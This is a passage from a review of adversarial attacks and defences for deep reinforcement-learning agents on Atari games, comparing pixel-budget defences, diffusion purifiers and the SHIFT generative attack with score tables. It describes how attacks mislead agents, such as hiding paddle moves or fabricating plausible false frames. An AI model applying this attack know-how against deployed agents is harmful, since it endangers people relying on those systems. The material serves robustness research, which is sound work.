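|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 18.7 | −21 |
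| Pong: WocaR-DQN | 21 | 21 | 19.7 | −21 |
| Pong: RADIAL-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −21 |
| Freeway: SA-DQN | 30 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Freeway: WocaR-DQN | 31.2 | 24.9 | 12.3 | 21.6 |
| Freeway: RADIAL-DQN | 33.4 | 33.4 | 32.8 | 21.6 |

RADIAL-DQN performs very well at small budgets. In Freeway it scored 33.4 in nearly every test at 1/255 and 3/255, close to the score of an undefended DQN that is not under attack, while Sun and Zheng's purifying defence scored between 28 and 32. The two scores of 21.6 at 15/255 are not evidence of resistance, because an agent that always moves forward scores about the same.

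The collapse at 15/255 needs careful interpretation because Sun and Zheng tested RADIAL-DQN models that Oikarinen and colleagues had trained for a budget of only 1/255. The models do hold up somewhat beyond their training budget. In Oikarinen and colleagues' own tests under PGD at 5/255, RADIAL-DQN still scored 21 in Pong, whereas SA-DQN, also trained at 1/255, dropped to −19.75.

Sun and Zheng give two reasons to doubt that training for a larger budget would solve the problem. IBP's bounds are likely to be loose for large perturbations, so the policy may be penalised for dangers that don't exist. The Q-network may also be unable to learn to keep the same action across such a large ball. In addition, a defender would have to know the attacker's budget in advance.

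Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe a related problem with training against actual attacks. An attack of fixed strength is too destructive in some situations and too weak in others. They adjust the strength to each situation so that the agent can always earn a set share of the reward at stake, and this worked better than a fixed strength.

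### Is the effort wasted on impossible images?

The main objection to the first view is that it means training the agent on images no game produces. If we could tell which frames were valid, the defence could ignore nearly the whole ball, and the network's task would be far easier.

Defenders of the first view can reply that attackers send invalid frames, so an agent that acts well only on valid ones has no protection. The number of images in the ball also matters less than it seems, because IBP bounds the network's outputs for the whole ball in one calculation.

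The reply is convincing at small budgets, where RADIAL-DQN gives up almost nothing for its safety. The objection is stronger at large budgets. The attacker sends one image per frame, but the network has to keep its action steady on every image in the ball, and the bounds add cases that can't occur. Nakanishi and colleagues make a similar objection, that the ball doesn't account for which perturbations are likely. They replace its hard limit with a penalty on attacks that stray from the expected kind of noise.

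The ball also leaves out many harmless-looking changes. For example, brightening a whole frame by 20 grey levels moves no objects, but it takes the frame outside a ball of radius 15/255. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only perturbations of limited size. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) reports that agents trained with SA-DQN's penalty or with RADIAL can be less robust than ordinary agents to changes in brightness, contrast or rotation.

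## Second view: bring the frame back to the set of valid frames

The attacker may send any image in the ε-ball around the true frame, but the true frame is always valid because the game drew it. The second view builds a defence on this fact. A defender who can tell valid frames from invalid ones can search for the true frame among only the valid frames within ε of the received image.

### When only one valid frame fits

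The budget works in both directions. If the perturbed frame s̃ is within ε of the true frame s in every pixel, then s is also within ε of s̃. The true frame must therefore belong to the set

C(s̃) = S\* ∩ B_ε(s̃)

which contains the valid frames in the ball around the image the agent received. Nearly all the images in that ball are invalid, so C(s̃) may be tiny.

Suppose that two valid frames, u and v, both belong to it. Each is within ε of s̃, so in every pixel i

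|uᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ |uᵢ − s̃ᵢ| + |s̃ᵢ − vᵢ| ≤ 2ε

Two valid frames that differ by more than 2ε in even one pixel therefore can't both fit the received image. If every pair of valid frames differs by that much in some pixel, only the true frame fits, so the defender recovers it exactly, whatever the attacker did within the budget.

If instead two valid frames differ by 2ε or less in every pixel, the attacker can send the image halfway between them. That image is within ε of both, so a defence cannot tell from that image alone which one the game drew.

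Checking each pixel against the budget is more reliable than choosing the valid frame closest in straight-line distance. For example, a wrong but valid frame might differ from the true one by 40 levels in one pixel and by 10 levels in ten others. With a budget of 15/255, the attacker can shift all eleven pixels by 15 levels towards the wrong frame. The image is then about 50 levels from the true frame in straight-line distance but only about 30 from the wrong one. The defender can still rule out the wrong frame because it differs from the image by 25 levels in the first pixel, which exceeds the budget.

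### Testing the condition on Pong

JAXAtari, a re-creation of Atari games for AI research, lists the colours of Pong's background, paddles and ball. The usual conversion to grey (0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue) gives these levels:

| | Red, green, blue | Grey level | Range under a budget of 15/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 144, 72, 17 | 87 | 72–102 |
| Agent's paddle | 92, 186, 92 | 147 | 132–162 |
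| Opponent's paddle | 213, 130, 74 | 148 | 133–163 |
| Ball | 236, 236, 236 | 236 | 221–251 |

Two valid frames can always be told apart after an attack of 15/255 only if they differ by more than 30 levels in at least one pixel. Frames on the original screen meet this condition, since even a one-pixel move changes some pixels by 149 levels for the ball and by 60 or 61 for a paddle. The attacker would need a budget of 30/255 to hide a move of the agent's paddle and 75/255 to hide a move of the ball.

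Shrinking the screen makes these differences smaller. The standard code for this step, the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing*, takes the brighter value of each pixel over the last two screens, then averages areas to get an 84 × 84 image. Each new pixel covers 2.5 rows and about 1.9 columns of the old screen.

If the agent's paddle moves by one row, that row makes up at most 0.4 of a new pixel's height, so no pixel changes by more than 0.4 × 60 = 24 levels. This is below 30, so the condition fails. With a budget of 12/255 or more, the attacker can send an image that fits both positions of the paddle. Larger moves are harder to hide. Where the paddle covers a pixel's whole width, a move of three rows changes at least one pixel by 36 levels or more.

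The ball contrasts more with the background. Moving it one row can change a pixel by about 60 levels if the ball fills the pixel's width, but by only about 30 if it fills half, so some small moves are right at the limit at 15/255.

These failures probably do little harm, because the best action is usually the same when a paddle or ball is a row or so away. At 3/255 the limit is 6 levels, and moving the paddle by even one row normally changes some pixels by more than that.

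### Resetting and snapping pixels

The simplest repair is to reset the constant elements. In Pong, the defender can overwrite the white bar with its fixed grey level before the frame reaches the agent. The attacker then loses control of the bar but can still change the rest of the frame. If a network simply computes a weighted sum of its pixels, with weights of similar size, resetting a tenth of the pixels removes only about a tenth of the shift the attacker can cause. An undefended DQN loses every point when the attack changes pixels by a single grey level, so a reduction of this size is unlikely to protect it.

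A stronger repair sets every pixel to the nearest grey the game uses. In Pong, the defender can turn everything below 117 into background, everything above 192 into ball, and everything between into paddle. As the table shows, a perturbation of up to 15/255 doesn't push any pixel across these thresholds, so the repair returns every pixel to its original level. The two paddles differ by one level, but each stays on its own side of the screen, so the defender can tell them apart by position.

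On the original screen, this recovers the true frame exactly for any budget below 30/255, so the agent makes the same move it would have made without an attack. An ordinary DQN therefore has, without extra training, the kind of guarantee that defences under the first view try to achieve through training.

However, the usual attacks change the frame after shrinking, and snapping can then enlarge the attacker's change at the edges of objects. A pixel along the top of the agent's paddle can have level 87, 99, 111, 123, 135 or 147, depending on how many half-rows the paddle covers. Snapping to the pure greys turns 111 into 87. If an attacker raises that pixel by 7 levels, to 118, it snaps to 147 instead, so a change of 7 levels becomes one of 60. The defender could add the in-between greys to the list, but they are only 12 levels apart, so this works only up to a budget of 5/255.

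In Pong, the defender could also find the ball and paddles, read the two scores and redraw the whole frame from these six numbers. Each game would need its own program, which gives up the main advantage of an agent that learns from pixels alone.

### Learning the greys from play

In *Mitigating Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Reinforcement Learning via Vector Quantization*, Luu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the program learn the list of greys. They give each pixel position its own short list, called a codebook, and replace each incoming value with the closest entry. In their Atari tests, each codebook had four entries. Separate codebooks suit a game screen because a pixel in the bar needs only one value, while a pixel in the ball's path needs several.

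Training moves each codebook entry towards the pixel values that are closest to it. The agent sees different frames as it improves, so Luu and colleagues update the codebooks slowly while it is weak and faster once its estimated rewards rise. The agent learns to play on the simplified frames from the start.

The method tries to give the agent the same simplified frame whether or not someone has attacked the original, rather than to restore the true frame. For a class of smooth policies, Luu and colleagues prove that the reward lost under attack is at most a constant times the largest distance between the two simplified frames. With fewer entries, the attacker must push a pixel further to reach the next one, so the distance is zero more often, but the simplified frame also loses more detail.

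In Freeway, Luu and colleagues' agent scored 32.9 under PGD at 3/255 and 28.1 at 5/255, while an ordinary DQN scored 0 at both. Rounding all pixels to evenly spaced levels gave 32.7 and 27.8. Luu and colleagues take their agent's higher scores as evidence for learned codebooks, but the differences are smaller than the standard errors. In Pong, their agent played perfectly without an attack but fell to −20.3 at 10/255.

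The method also combines well with the first view. In Freeway at 5/255, RADIAL-DQN scored 28.5 alone and 32.4 with codebooks. Simplifying the frame removes many of the perturbations, so the policy has fewer to withstand.

A codebook treats each pixel separately, so it can't check whether the pixels together form a frame the game could draw. Two image-classification methods presented in 2018 were already designed to model whole images. PixelDefend learns to estimate how probable an image is and searches near the received image for a more probable one. Defense-GAN trains a network to generate clean images and replaces the received image with the closest one it can generate. Sun and Zheng applied this idea to Atari with a newer kind of image model.

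### The diffusion purifier of DP-DQN

Sun and Zheng first consider using the set C(s̃) directly, but note that it is hard to check whether an image is valid or to find the valid images nearby. Their defence, DP-DQN, approximates the set with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images.

To train one, the defender takes clean frames and adds noise in many small steps. Each step computes

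xᵢ = √(1 − βᵢ) · xᵢ₋₁ + √βᵢ · z

where x₀ is the clean frame, z is fresh random noise and βᵢ is a small number that sets the strength of the step. After enough steps only noise is left. The network learns to undo these steps one at a time. An image generator starts from pure noise and runs all the steps backwards, which produces a new image. DP-DQN starts from the received frame and runs only the last few, treating the perturbation as noise that still has to go.

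The defence works as follows:

1. An ordinary trained agent plays 30 games without an attack, and the defender stores the frames.
2. The defender trains the diffusion model on these frames.
3. During play, the model runs a few denoising steps on each received frame. The steps are partly random, so repeating them gives different results, and the model produces four candidate frames.
4. The Q-network estimates the value of every action on each candidate, and the agent takes the action whose lowest value across the four is highest.

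The Q-network starts as an ordinary DQN and trains for another million frames, during which the purifier processes both true and perturbed frames. The network therefore learns to play from purified frames, so any distortions the purifier introduces matter less. Sun and Zheng found that purifying both true and perturbed frames in Pong reduced the distance between them at all three budgets.

As in Luu and colleagues' method, the agent only needs its input to be nearly the same with and without an attack. It doesn't need the exact true frame. Purifiers for photographs also seem to work this way. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that these purifiers rarely restore the original image and mostly smooth the perturbation into something more uniform.

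*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) gives the usual explanation of why purifiers work. Adding noise makes a clean image and its perturbed version more alike, so removing the noise gives similar results for both. Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, while too much destroys the image's content.

For Atari frames, noise can't be the whole explanation. A perturbation that shifts all 7,056 pixels by 15 levels moves the frame a straight-line distance of 84 × 15 = 1,260 levels. Random noise of about 10 levels per pixel moves the frame by only about 10 levels in that direction, which is far too little to hide the perturbation. The slower version of DP-DQN adds no noise before denoising. The correction must therefore come mostly from what the model has learned about Pong. For example, the bar is 236 in every training frame, so the model is likely to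 move a bar pixel at 221 back up.

### Scores and speed

Sun and Zheng tested two versions, DP-DQN-O with the standard diffusion model and DP-DQN-F with a distilled one. In distillation, a new model learns to do in one step what the old model did in two. Repeating this cuts 1,024 steps to as few as eight. The table gives each version's lowest score under PGD, MinBest and PA-AD.

| | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 15/255 |
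|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: DP-DQN-O | 19.9 | 19.9 | 19.8 | 19.3 |
| Pong: DP-DQN-F | 20.8 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 18.2 |
| Freeway: DP-DQN-O | 28.8 | 28.6 | 28.3 | 28.6 |
| Freeway: DP-DQN-F | 31.2 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 28.9 |

The purifier makes a large difference at an attack budget of 15/255. Under PGD in Pong, DP-DQN-O scored 19.7, while RADIAL-DQN lost every point. Both agents had trained for a budget of 1/255. In Freeway, both versions of DP-DQN stayed far above the 21 points an agent gets by always moving forward.

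The defence somewhat reduces reward when nobody attacks. In Pong the loss is at most about one point, but in Freeway DP-DQN-O makes about five fewer crossings per game than an ordinary DQN. At small budgets RADIAL-DQN is better in both games. Sun and Zheng suspect that no single policy can be best against every kind of attack.

They also describe the defence as independent of the attacker's budget. This is true of the policy, which stayed the same in all tests, but they adjusted the purifier. DP-DQN-O ran 10 denoising steps at the two smaller budgets and 30 at 15/255. For DP-DQN-F in Pong, they chose the noise level, the number of steps and the distilled model separately for each attack and budget, with noise levels from 1/255 to 10/255. A defender couldn't choose settings this way, because they wouldn't know which attack was coming.

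For DP-DQN-O this is a minor problem, because extra steps only made the agent slower in Freeway, so a defender could always run 30 steps. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that fixed settings can be enough. It tested purifiers for an AI agent that chooses products on web pages, and found that estimating the strength or location of the perturbation from each image made the agent no more robust than using one fixed noise level.

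Speed is a bigger obstacle. An agent that acts on every fourth frame has to make 15 decisions per second, and DP-DQN-O manages only 6.6. DP-DQN-F processed 93 frames per second on the same graphics card, which is fast enough but far below SA-DQN's 502. Training DP-DQN-O took about 50 hours, including 18 for the ordinary DQN it starts from. WocaR-DQN took about as long in total, and SA-DQN took 12 hours less.

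### Frames missing from the training games

The purifier learns from the frames that one good player saw in 30 games, which leaves out many valid frames. A strong Pong player rarely lets the ball reach the edge behind its paddle, so the training data contains few such frames. If the agent makes a mistake under attack and reaches one, the purifier might move the ball to a position that is more common in the training data, and the agent would then act on the wrong frame. Frames that are rare in the training data are most likely to appear when an attack is already working, which is when the agent most needs the purifier.

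The codebook method gives some evidence that coverage matters. Luu and colleagues also tested it on simulated walking robots, with codebooks learned either during the agent's own training or from a fixed set of recordings. On a robustness scale from 0 to 100, codebooks learned during training raised the average score of a one-legged hopping robot by about 10 points, while those learned from recordings raised it by about 2. Luu and colleagues suggest that the recordings may not match the situations the final policy encounters. The two tests also used different learning algorithms, which may explain part of the difference.

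DP-DQN's scores show no sign of this problem, but they can't rule it out. An agent that scores 19 in Pong under attack has conceded only about two points, so it has hardly encountered unfamiliar game states.

The defender can also collect more varied frames. Sun and Zheng point out that the diffusion model needs only a set of clean frames, not complete games. Frames from random or deliberately bad players would fill many gaps, and an emulator produces them with little compute. For their GridWorld agent, Sun and Zheng used games with random moves to train the model that estimates the true state.

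The defence can also work with little clean data. In one test, Sun and Zheng kept the 30 clean games for the purifier but trained the policy in a version of Freeway under constant attack. DP-DQN-F still scored 29.0 under PGD at 1/255, about a point less than after clean training. Its worst score was 23.6, under PA-AD at 15/255.

### Attackers who take the purifier into account

DP-DQN's scores may come from attacks that were computed without accounting for its purifier. An attacker who knows about the purifier can look for a perturbation that still misleads the agent after purification. During training, Sun and Zheng computed the PGD attack on the Q-network alone, as if the agent acted directly on the received frame. They don't say whether their test attacks accounted for the purifier. If not, a score of 19.7 shows only that the purifier removes perturbations designed for an agent without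 one.

Results from image classification give reason to worry about this. Diffusion purifiers did very well there in early tests with standard attacks, but *DiffAttack* (2023) explains that these attacks often fail because working out how a pixel affects the result through many random denoising steps takes a lot of memory and gives unreliable answers. According to *AMRM-Pure* (2026), several studies have since found that tests with a widely used set of attacks overestimate how robust diffusion purifiers are.

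Better attacks sharply reduced the measured robustness. In *TARO* (2026), two standard diffusion purifiers fell to 0 per cent accuracy under an attack designed for such defences. That attack limits how visible the change is to a person rather than how much each pixel may change, so the result doesn't apply directly to an ε-ball. Newer purifiers did much better in the same test. In a small experiment in *Keep It Real* (2025), only 14.1 per cent of 64 initially correctly classified images were still classified correctly after 100 rounds of an attack through the purifier.

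Simpler repairs have the same weakness. Luu and colleagues see quantization as useful partly because it jumps from one value to the next, leaving an attacker no smooth gradient to follow. But attackers have found ways around such jumps. Lin and colleagues cite a test in which JPEG compression cut an attack's success rate on an AI agent from 93.3 to 21.6 per cent. When the attacker took the compression into account, the rate rose to 53.3 per cent.

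Diffusion purifiers may be harder to bypass than compression. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that a common shortcut for attacking through a purifier works well against filters and compression but much less well against diffusion, which changes even clean images substantially. Lin and colleagues found that a diffusion purifier kept their shopping agent 85 per cent accurate under strong perturbations, compared with at most 40 per cent for simple image processing that reduced accuracy on clean pages no more than the purifier did. The attacker in that comparison knew the agent's model but not the defence.

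The amount of computation the attack needs offers little protection, because an attacker can do most of it in advance. The experiment in *Keep It Real* occupied two powerful graphics cards for two days, or about an hour and a half of computing per image, which would be far too slow for a running game. But Tekgul and colleagues computed fixed perturbations before the game began, and other attackers train a network that then produces each perturbation in a few milliseconds.

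A better reply is that the recovery condition doesn't depend on what the attacker knows. If only one valid frame is within the attack budget of the received frame, a defence that finds it will defeat every attacker who stays within that budget, even one who has read the defence's code. Snapping pixels on Pong's original screen is such a defence. A learned purifier has no such guarantee, because its output may be invalid or differ from the received frame by more than the budget. The results from image classification are therefore evidence against using diffusion models to find the valid frame, but not against finding it by other means.

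They also apply less directly to Pong than to photographs. Valid Pong frames are few and mostly far apart, while valid photographs are too many to list and can be very similar even when they show different things. Purifying a Pong frame is therefore easier, but only a test with an attack built against DP-DQN could show how well a purifier does it.

### A purifier under planned attacks in Pong

He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, tested another diffusion purifier in Pong. They used *MimicDiffusion* (2023), an image-classification method that guides the denoising to resemble what the model would do with the clean image. They placed it in front of four agents, each trained with a different algorithm, and attacked them with nine methods. Their own attack chooses each perturbation based on earlier ones and its effect on future reward.

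| Attack | Scores of the four agents with MimicDiffusion |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5 to 20.5 |
| Single-step gradient attack | 18.7 to 19.3 |
| PA-AD | 13.6 to 14.4 |
| TSGE | 11.0 to 13.6 |
| PIA | 8.7 to 9.8 |
| AdvRL-GAN | 4.5 to 7.5 |
| He and colleagues' attack | 4.5 to 7.1 |

The purifier almost cancels the effect of the attack that treats each frame separately. The other five attacks in the table are designed for their effect on the whole game, and they do more damage, although the agents still win on average. He and colleagues don't say whether they trained these attacks with the purifier in place.

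Even the lowest scores are much better than the roughly −20 that undefended agents scored under He and colleagues' attack. They are also better than the scores of agents protected by training alone, which under the same attack were −12.1 to −8.0 for agents trained on perturbed frames and −9.5 to −1.5 for agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty. A simple filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours did almost as well as the purifier, with scores of 3.0 to 4.3. Much of the protection against this attack therefore seems to come from smoothing the image, which requires no knowledge of Pong.

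These scores aren't comparable with DP-DQN's, because He and colleagues limit the L2 norm of the whole perturbation to 1.5, while DP-DQN's limit applies to each pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the L2 limit covers a stack of four frames, an evenly spread perturbation changes each pixel by only about 2/255, which is less than the 3/255 at which DP-DQN-O still scored 19.8 or more.

But the attacker doesn't have to spread the change evenly. Turning a ball pixel into background takes a change of 149 levels, or 0.58, and a total of 1.5 is enough to do this to six pixels. He and colleagues describe their perturbations as barely visible, so they probably don't erase the ball, but the limit would allow it. An attacker who erased the ball could send an image that fits several valid frames with the ball in different places. No purifier could then identify the original frame from that image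 alone.

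## Third view: a frame can look valid and still mislead the agent

The first two views assume the attacker can change each pixel only slightly. On the third view, this assumption has made defences look stronger than they are. Sun and colleagues argue that current defences succeed largely because pixel-wise attacks barely change what a frame shows. An attacker who can move the ball or hide a car gives the agent a noise-free frame of a situation that doesn't exist, so keeping the agent's action steady or removing noise doesn't help.

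### Rotating, shifting and brightening the frame

Korkmaz challenged the ε-ball earlier, in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), using ordinary image edits: rotation, shifting, blurring, compression, and changes to perspective, brightness and contrast. The attacker applies the same edit to every frame and needs no access to the agent's network. Most of these edits immediately take a frame outside the ε-ball. For example, shifting a Pong frame by one pixel can change pixels at the edge of the game's ball by nearly 150 levels.

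Korkmaz measured the damage as a share of the points an agent could lose. In Pong, rotating the frame by 3 degrees, or shifting it by two pixels in one direction and one in the other, made an ordinary agent lose at least 99 per cent of those points. Agents trained with SA-DQN's penalty or with RADIAL lost all of them. Blurring made these two lose 80 and 90 per cent respectively. In Bank Heist, though, blurring made the SA-DQN agent lose only 0.3 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for an ordinary agent, so the penalty can protect against some changes outside the norm ball.

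To estimate whether a person would notice the edits, Korkmaz used LPIPS, a distance based on how an image-recognition network responds to two pictures. In Pong, the rotated frame was 0.10 from the true one, compared with 0.61 for a standard pixel-wise attack. But some of these edits are easy to see. Sun and colleagues say that people easily notice the 3-degree rotation. The brightness setting for Pong multiplies each grey level by 1.7 and adds 40, which would raise the background from 87 to about 188.

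The tests with weaker edits are more convincing. Korkmaz found that when brightness was raised by 3.1 to 20, the performance of an agent trained against pixel-wise attacks collapsed, while an ordinary agent's performance barely dropped. Korkmaz explains that pixel-wise attacks mostly add fine detail, and that training against fine detail leaves an agent more vulnerable to broader changes.

### What a diffusion defence can undo

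Sun and colleagues tested four of these edits against DMBP, a defence that uses a diffusion model and the last few frames to reconstruct the true frame. The table gives the Pong scores.

| Edit | Undefended DQN | SA-DQN | DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | −21 | 11 | 20 |
| Blur | −21 | −20 | 20 |
| Rotation by 1 degree | −20 | −18 | 14.6 |
| Shift by one pixel | −21 | −21 | 17.8 |

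DMBP recovers most of the score. Sun and colleagues explain that brightening or shifting the picture leaves the distance between the ball and the paddles unchanged. The frame still holds the information the agent needs, and a defence that corrects the picture lets the agent use it again. The edits did less harm in Freeway, where the undefended agent still scored between 18 and 26.6, and the agent with DMBP scored between 27.2 and 33.2.

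For the larger rotation and shift that Korkmaz used in Pong, Sun and colleagues first trained DMBP's diffusion model further on randomly rotated or shifted frames. DMBP then scored 20 against the rotation and 18.8 against the shift. Such edits can therefore be reversed, but the defender may need to know what kind of edit to expect.

### Five properties of an attacked frame

Sun and colleagues define five properties to describe an attack that a defence can't undo in this way. The strictest is validity in the sense used so far, which means that the game can produce the frame.

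A generative model rarely meets this standard, so they also define realistic frames. A frame s is realistic if

‖s − Proj(s)‖₂ ≤ δ₁

where Proj(s) is the valid frame closest to s in straight-line distance and δ₁ is a threshold. Suppose Pong's white bar fills one row of 84 pixels and all of them are at 235 instead of 236. The frame is invalid, but it is only about 9 levels from a valid one, so it counts as realistic under any threshold above that.

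A semantics-changing frame is one whose closest valid frame is not the true frame, such as a Pong frame that shows the ball in the wrong half. The definition applies whether or not the change matters for the game. If an attacker shifts the whole picture sideways by one pixel, the closest valid frame probably has the ball about one pixel to the side of its true position. Strictly speaking, some of Korkmaz's edits therefore change the semantics, though too little to affect the best move.

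The other two properties concern the sequence of frames. Let H be the last k frames the agent saw, each replaced by its closest valid frame. A new frame is history-aligned if

Pr( the true frame is a closest valid frame to s̃ | H ) > 0

A frame is history-aligned if the game could have continued from H to the situation the frame shows. If the ball has been moving steadily to the right, a frame with the ball at the far left is not history-aligned. Neither is a Freeway frame in which a car suddenly appears in the middle of a lane.

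Finally, the frames are trajectory-faithful if they stay close to what really happened:

Σ ‖oᵢ − sᵢ‖₂ ≤ δ₂

Here oᵢ is the frame the agent saw at step i, sᵢ is the true frame, and the sum covers the last k steps. A Freeway frame with one added car remains fairly faithful because few pixels change, but a frame that shows the chicken on the far side of the road and every car in a different place does not.

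### How SHIFT makes a false frame

Attackers had used generative models on Atari agents before. Yu and Sun, in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), trained a network to produce altered frames that a second network could not distinguish from real ones. The attack used only the agent's outputs and lowered its score in Pong from 20.62 to −12.07. They called the frames "semantically natural", but penalised any difference from the true frame, so the changes were tiny and mostly affected areas such as the paddle. Without the second network, the attack lowered the score by a further 8.6 points, but the changes were about 19 times as large.

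SHIFT, an attack by Sun and colleagues, has no pixel budget. The attacker first records unattacked games and trains a diffusion model on them to generate the next frame from the previous frames and actions. During an attack, the model starts from noise and forms a frame in five steps. At each step, the attacker adjusts the image so that the agent will choose an action that is bad in the true situation. A second adjustment makes the image look more like an ordinary frame of the game. The finished frame looks plausible but misrepresents what is happening in the game. The same diffusion model works against any agent that plays that game, but the attacker must train a new one for each game.

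The attack has two variants, which differ in the history they give the model:

- SHIFT-O uses the true history. Its frames follow the real game but contain a false detail. In one Freeway example it adds a car, and the chicken waits for no reason.
- SHIFT-I uses the frames that the agent has already seen, including false ones. It builds up an imaginary game that continues from frame to frame. In the Freeway example, the agent sees an open road and walks into a real car.

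In the AirSim driving simulator, SHIFT-O removes the pedestrians from a crossing, while SHIFT-I shows the view as if the car had already passed the crossing.

### The claimed trilemma

Sun and colleagues claim that existing attacks face a trilemma, because each achieves at most two of three properties.

| | Semantic change | History-aligned | Trajectory-faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-wise attacks with a small budget | no | yes | yes |
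| Small rotations, shifts and similar edits | no | yes | yes |
| SHIFT-O | yes | imperfectly | yes |
| SHIFT-I | yes | yes | no |

SHIFT-O struggles to stay consistent with earlier frames because objects appear or vanish abruptly. SHIFT-I avoids this, but its imaginary game can drift far from the real one, so a single true frame could reveal the attack.

They call the trilemma "fundamental" but don't prove that it must hold, and they leave open whether a better attack could achieve all three properties. Their measurements don't settle this either. They measure history alignment by the Wasserstein distance, which is how much pixel brightness has to move to turn one frame into the next. In Freeway, the distances in thousandths were 0.89 for SHIFT-O, 0.84 for SHIFT-I and 0.81 for PGD at 1/255, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3. These differences are too small to show that SHIFT-O fits the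 history less well.

Whether the trilemma holds also depends on the threshold δ₂. Suppose Pong's ball covers four pixels of the shrunken frame. Moving it elsewhere changes eight pixels by 149 levels each, a straight-line distance of about 420 levels. MinBest with a budget of 5/255 changes a frame by about the same distance. If δ₂ is loose enough to count that MinBest attack as faithful, an attack that moves the ball anywhere in the frame also counts as faithful. An attack that showed the ball following a false but believable path would then have all three properties. The trilemma therefore holds in Pong only if "faithful" means very close to the true frame.

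### How the defences score

Sun and colleagues tested SHIFT on four Atari games, the shooting game Doom and AirSim. They attacked an undefended DQN and five defences: SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN, CAR-DQN, DP-DQN and DMBP. They did not test RADIAL-DQN, the best defence at small budgets in Sun and Zheng's tests. The table gives the average scores over 10 runs with an attack on every frame.

| | Pong, SHIFT-O | Pong, SHIFT-I | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I |
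|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 |
| SA-DQN | −21.0 | −20.8 | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| WocaR-DQN | −21.0 | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | −21.0 | 10.2 | 15.0 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | −21.0 | 21.8 | 10.6 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | −20.6 | 22.0 | 19.2 |

Under SHIFT, nearly every defence loses almost every point in Pong. DP-DQN never scored below 18 in Sun and Zheng's tests with pixel-wise attacks, but it falls to about −21 under SHIFT. The results in Bank Heist and Road Runner are similar. An undefended agent scores 680 in Bank Heist without an attack, but no defence scored more than 20 there under SHIFT.

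Sun and colleagues also compared several attacks on DP-DQN in Freeway. PGD at 15/255 changed 3.2 per cent of the agent's actions and left it with 29.0 points. SHIFT-O changed 22.8 per cent and left it with 21.8, about what an agent earns by always moving forward. SHIFT-I changed 51.4 per cent and left it with 10.6, so the agent would have scored higher by always moving forward. A 1-degree rotation changed more actions than SHIFT-O, 26.9 per cent, but left the agent with 27.2 points. SHIFT-O did more harm than the rotation because it is designed to cause actions that are bad in the true situation.

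Under SHIFT-I, DP-DQN scored −303 in Doom and 4.8 in AirSim, compared with 75.4 and 40.3 for the undefended agent without an attack. Some of the other averages are uncertain, such as DMBP's −184.8 in Doom under SHIFT-O, which has a standard deviation of 231.7. The attack also worked against agents trained with PPO, a different learning algorithm. A PPO agent defended by DMBP scored 20.8 in Pong under PGD at 1/255, but −12.3 under SHIFT-O.

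The diffusion defences do better when SHIFT-O attacks only a quarter of the frames, the ones where the choice of action matters most. In Pong, DP-DQN then scored −9.2 and DMBP −9.8, while the undefended agent scored −20.8. In Freeway, DP-DQN scored 28.0 and DMBP 31.0.

SHIFT-I keeps showing its imaginary game between attacks, so the agent never returns to true frames. Only the attacked frames push the agent towards a bad action. In Pong and Freeway, SHIFT-I gains little from attacking more often. DP-DQN scored 7.4 in Freeway when SHIFT-I attacked a quarter of the frames, less than when it attacked all of them. In AirSim, however, every agent scored lower when SHIFT-I attacked all frames. DP-DQN, for example, scored 4.8 instead of 10.5.

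### Did pixel-wise attacks make the defences look too strong?

The large gap between PGD and SHIFT supports the third view, but the two attacks may differ in more than semantic change. Sun and colleagues assume that the SHIFT attacker knows the agent's policy and all its defences, and sees every true frame. They also set the attack's strength separately for different games and defences. If the PGD attack targeted only the Q-network and did not account for the purifier, part of the gap comes from this difference in knowledge. A fair test would give both attackers the same access to the defence.

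Some pixel-wise attacks are strong. In He and colleagues' tests on purified Pong agents, Yu and Sun's attack was among the most damaging, even though its changes are tiny. Attackers also still use pixel budgets. *CIVA* (2026) attacks agents that learn a model of their environment, in Pong among other tasks, and describes a budget of 24/255 as a good compromise between strength and stealth. At that budget, more pairs of valid frames become impossible to tell apart, so even a pixel-wise attacker can hide some movements of the ball or a paddle.

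Supporters of the first view can also reply that SHIFT falls outside the conditions of their guarantees. SA-DQN's guarantee covers the images in a ball of known size, and it remains true. CAR-DQN's theory assumes that the best action is the same for the true and the perturbed frame, an assumption SHIFT is designed to violate. The scores are therefore consistent with these guarantees, but they show how little the guarantees cover if a real attacker has no reason to stay within a pixel budget.

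The attack assumes that the attacker can see the original frame and knows the agent's policy. The first assumption is reasonable, since anyone who can replace the picture from a camera can normally see the original too. Knowing the policy is harder, although attackers can train a substitute. Speed is also an obstacle in Atari games. SHIFT needs about 0.2 seconds per frame on a single graphics card, which Sun and colleagues consider fast enough for real-time use. But at the usual 15 decisions per second, the attack would have to be three times as fast to replace every frame the agent sees.

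### A realistic frame may still be invalid

Sun and colleagues can't compute the distance to the closest valid frame, so they estimate realism with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. After training on clean frames, it should rebuild normal frames well and unusual ones badly. In Freeway, the average error was 1.02 for SHIFT-O and 1.05 for SHIFT-I, compared with 4.36 for PGD at 15/255.

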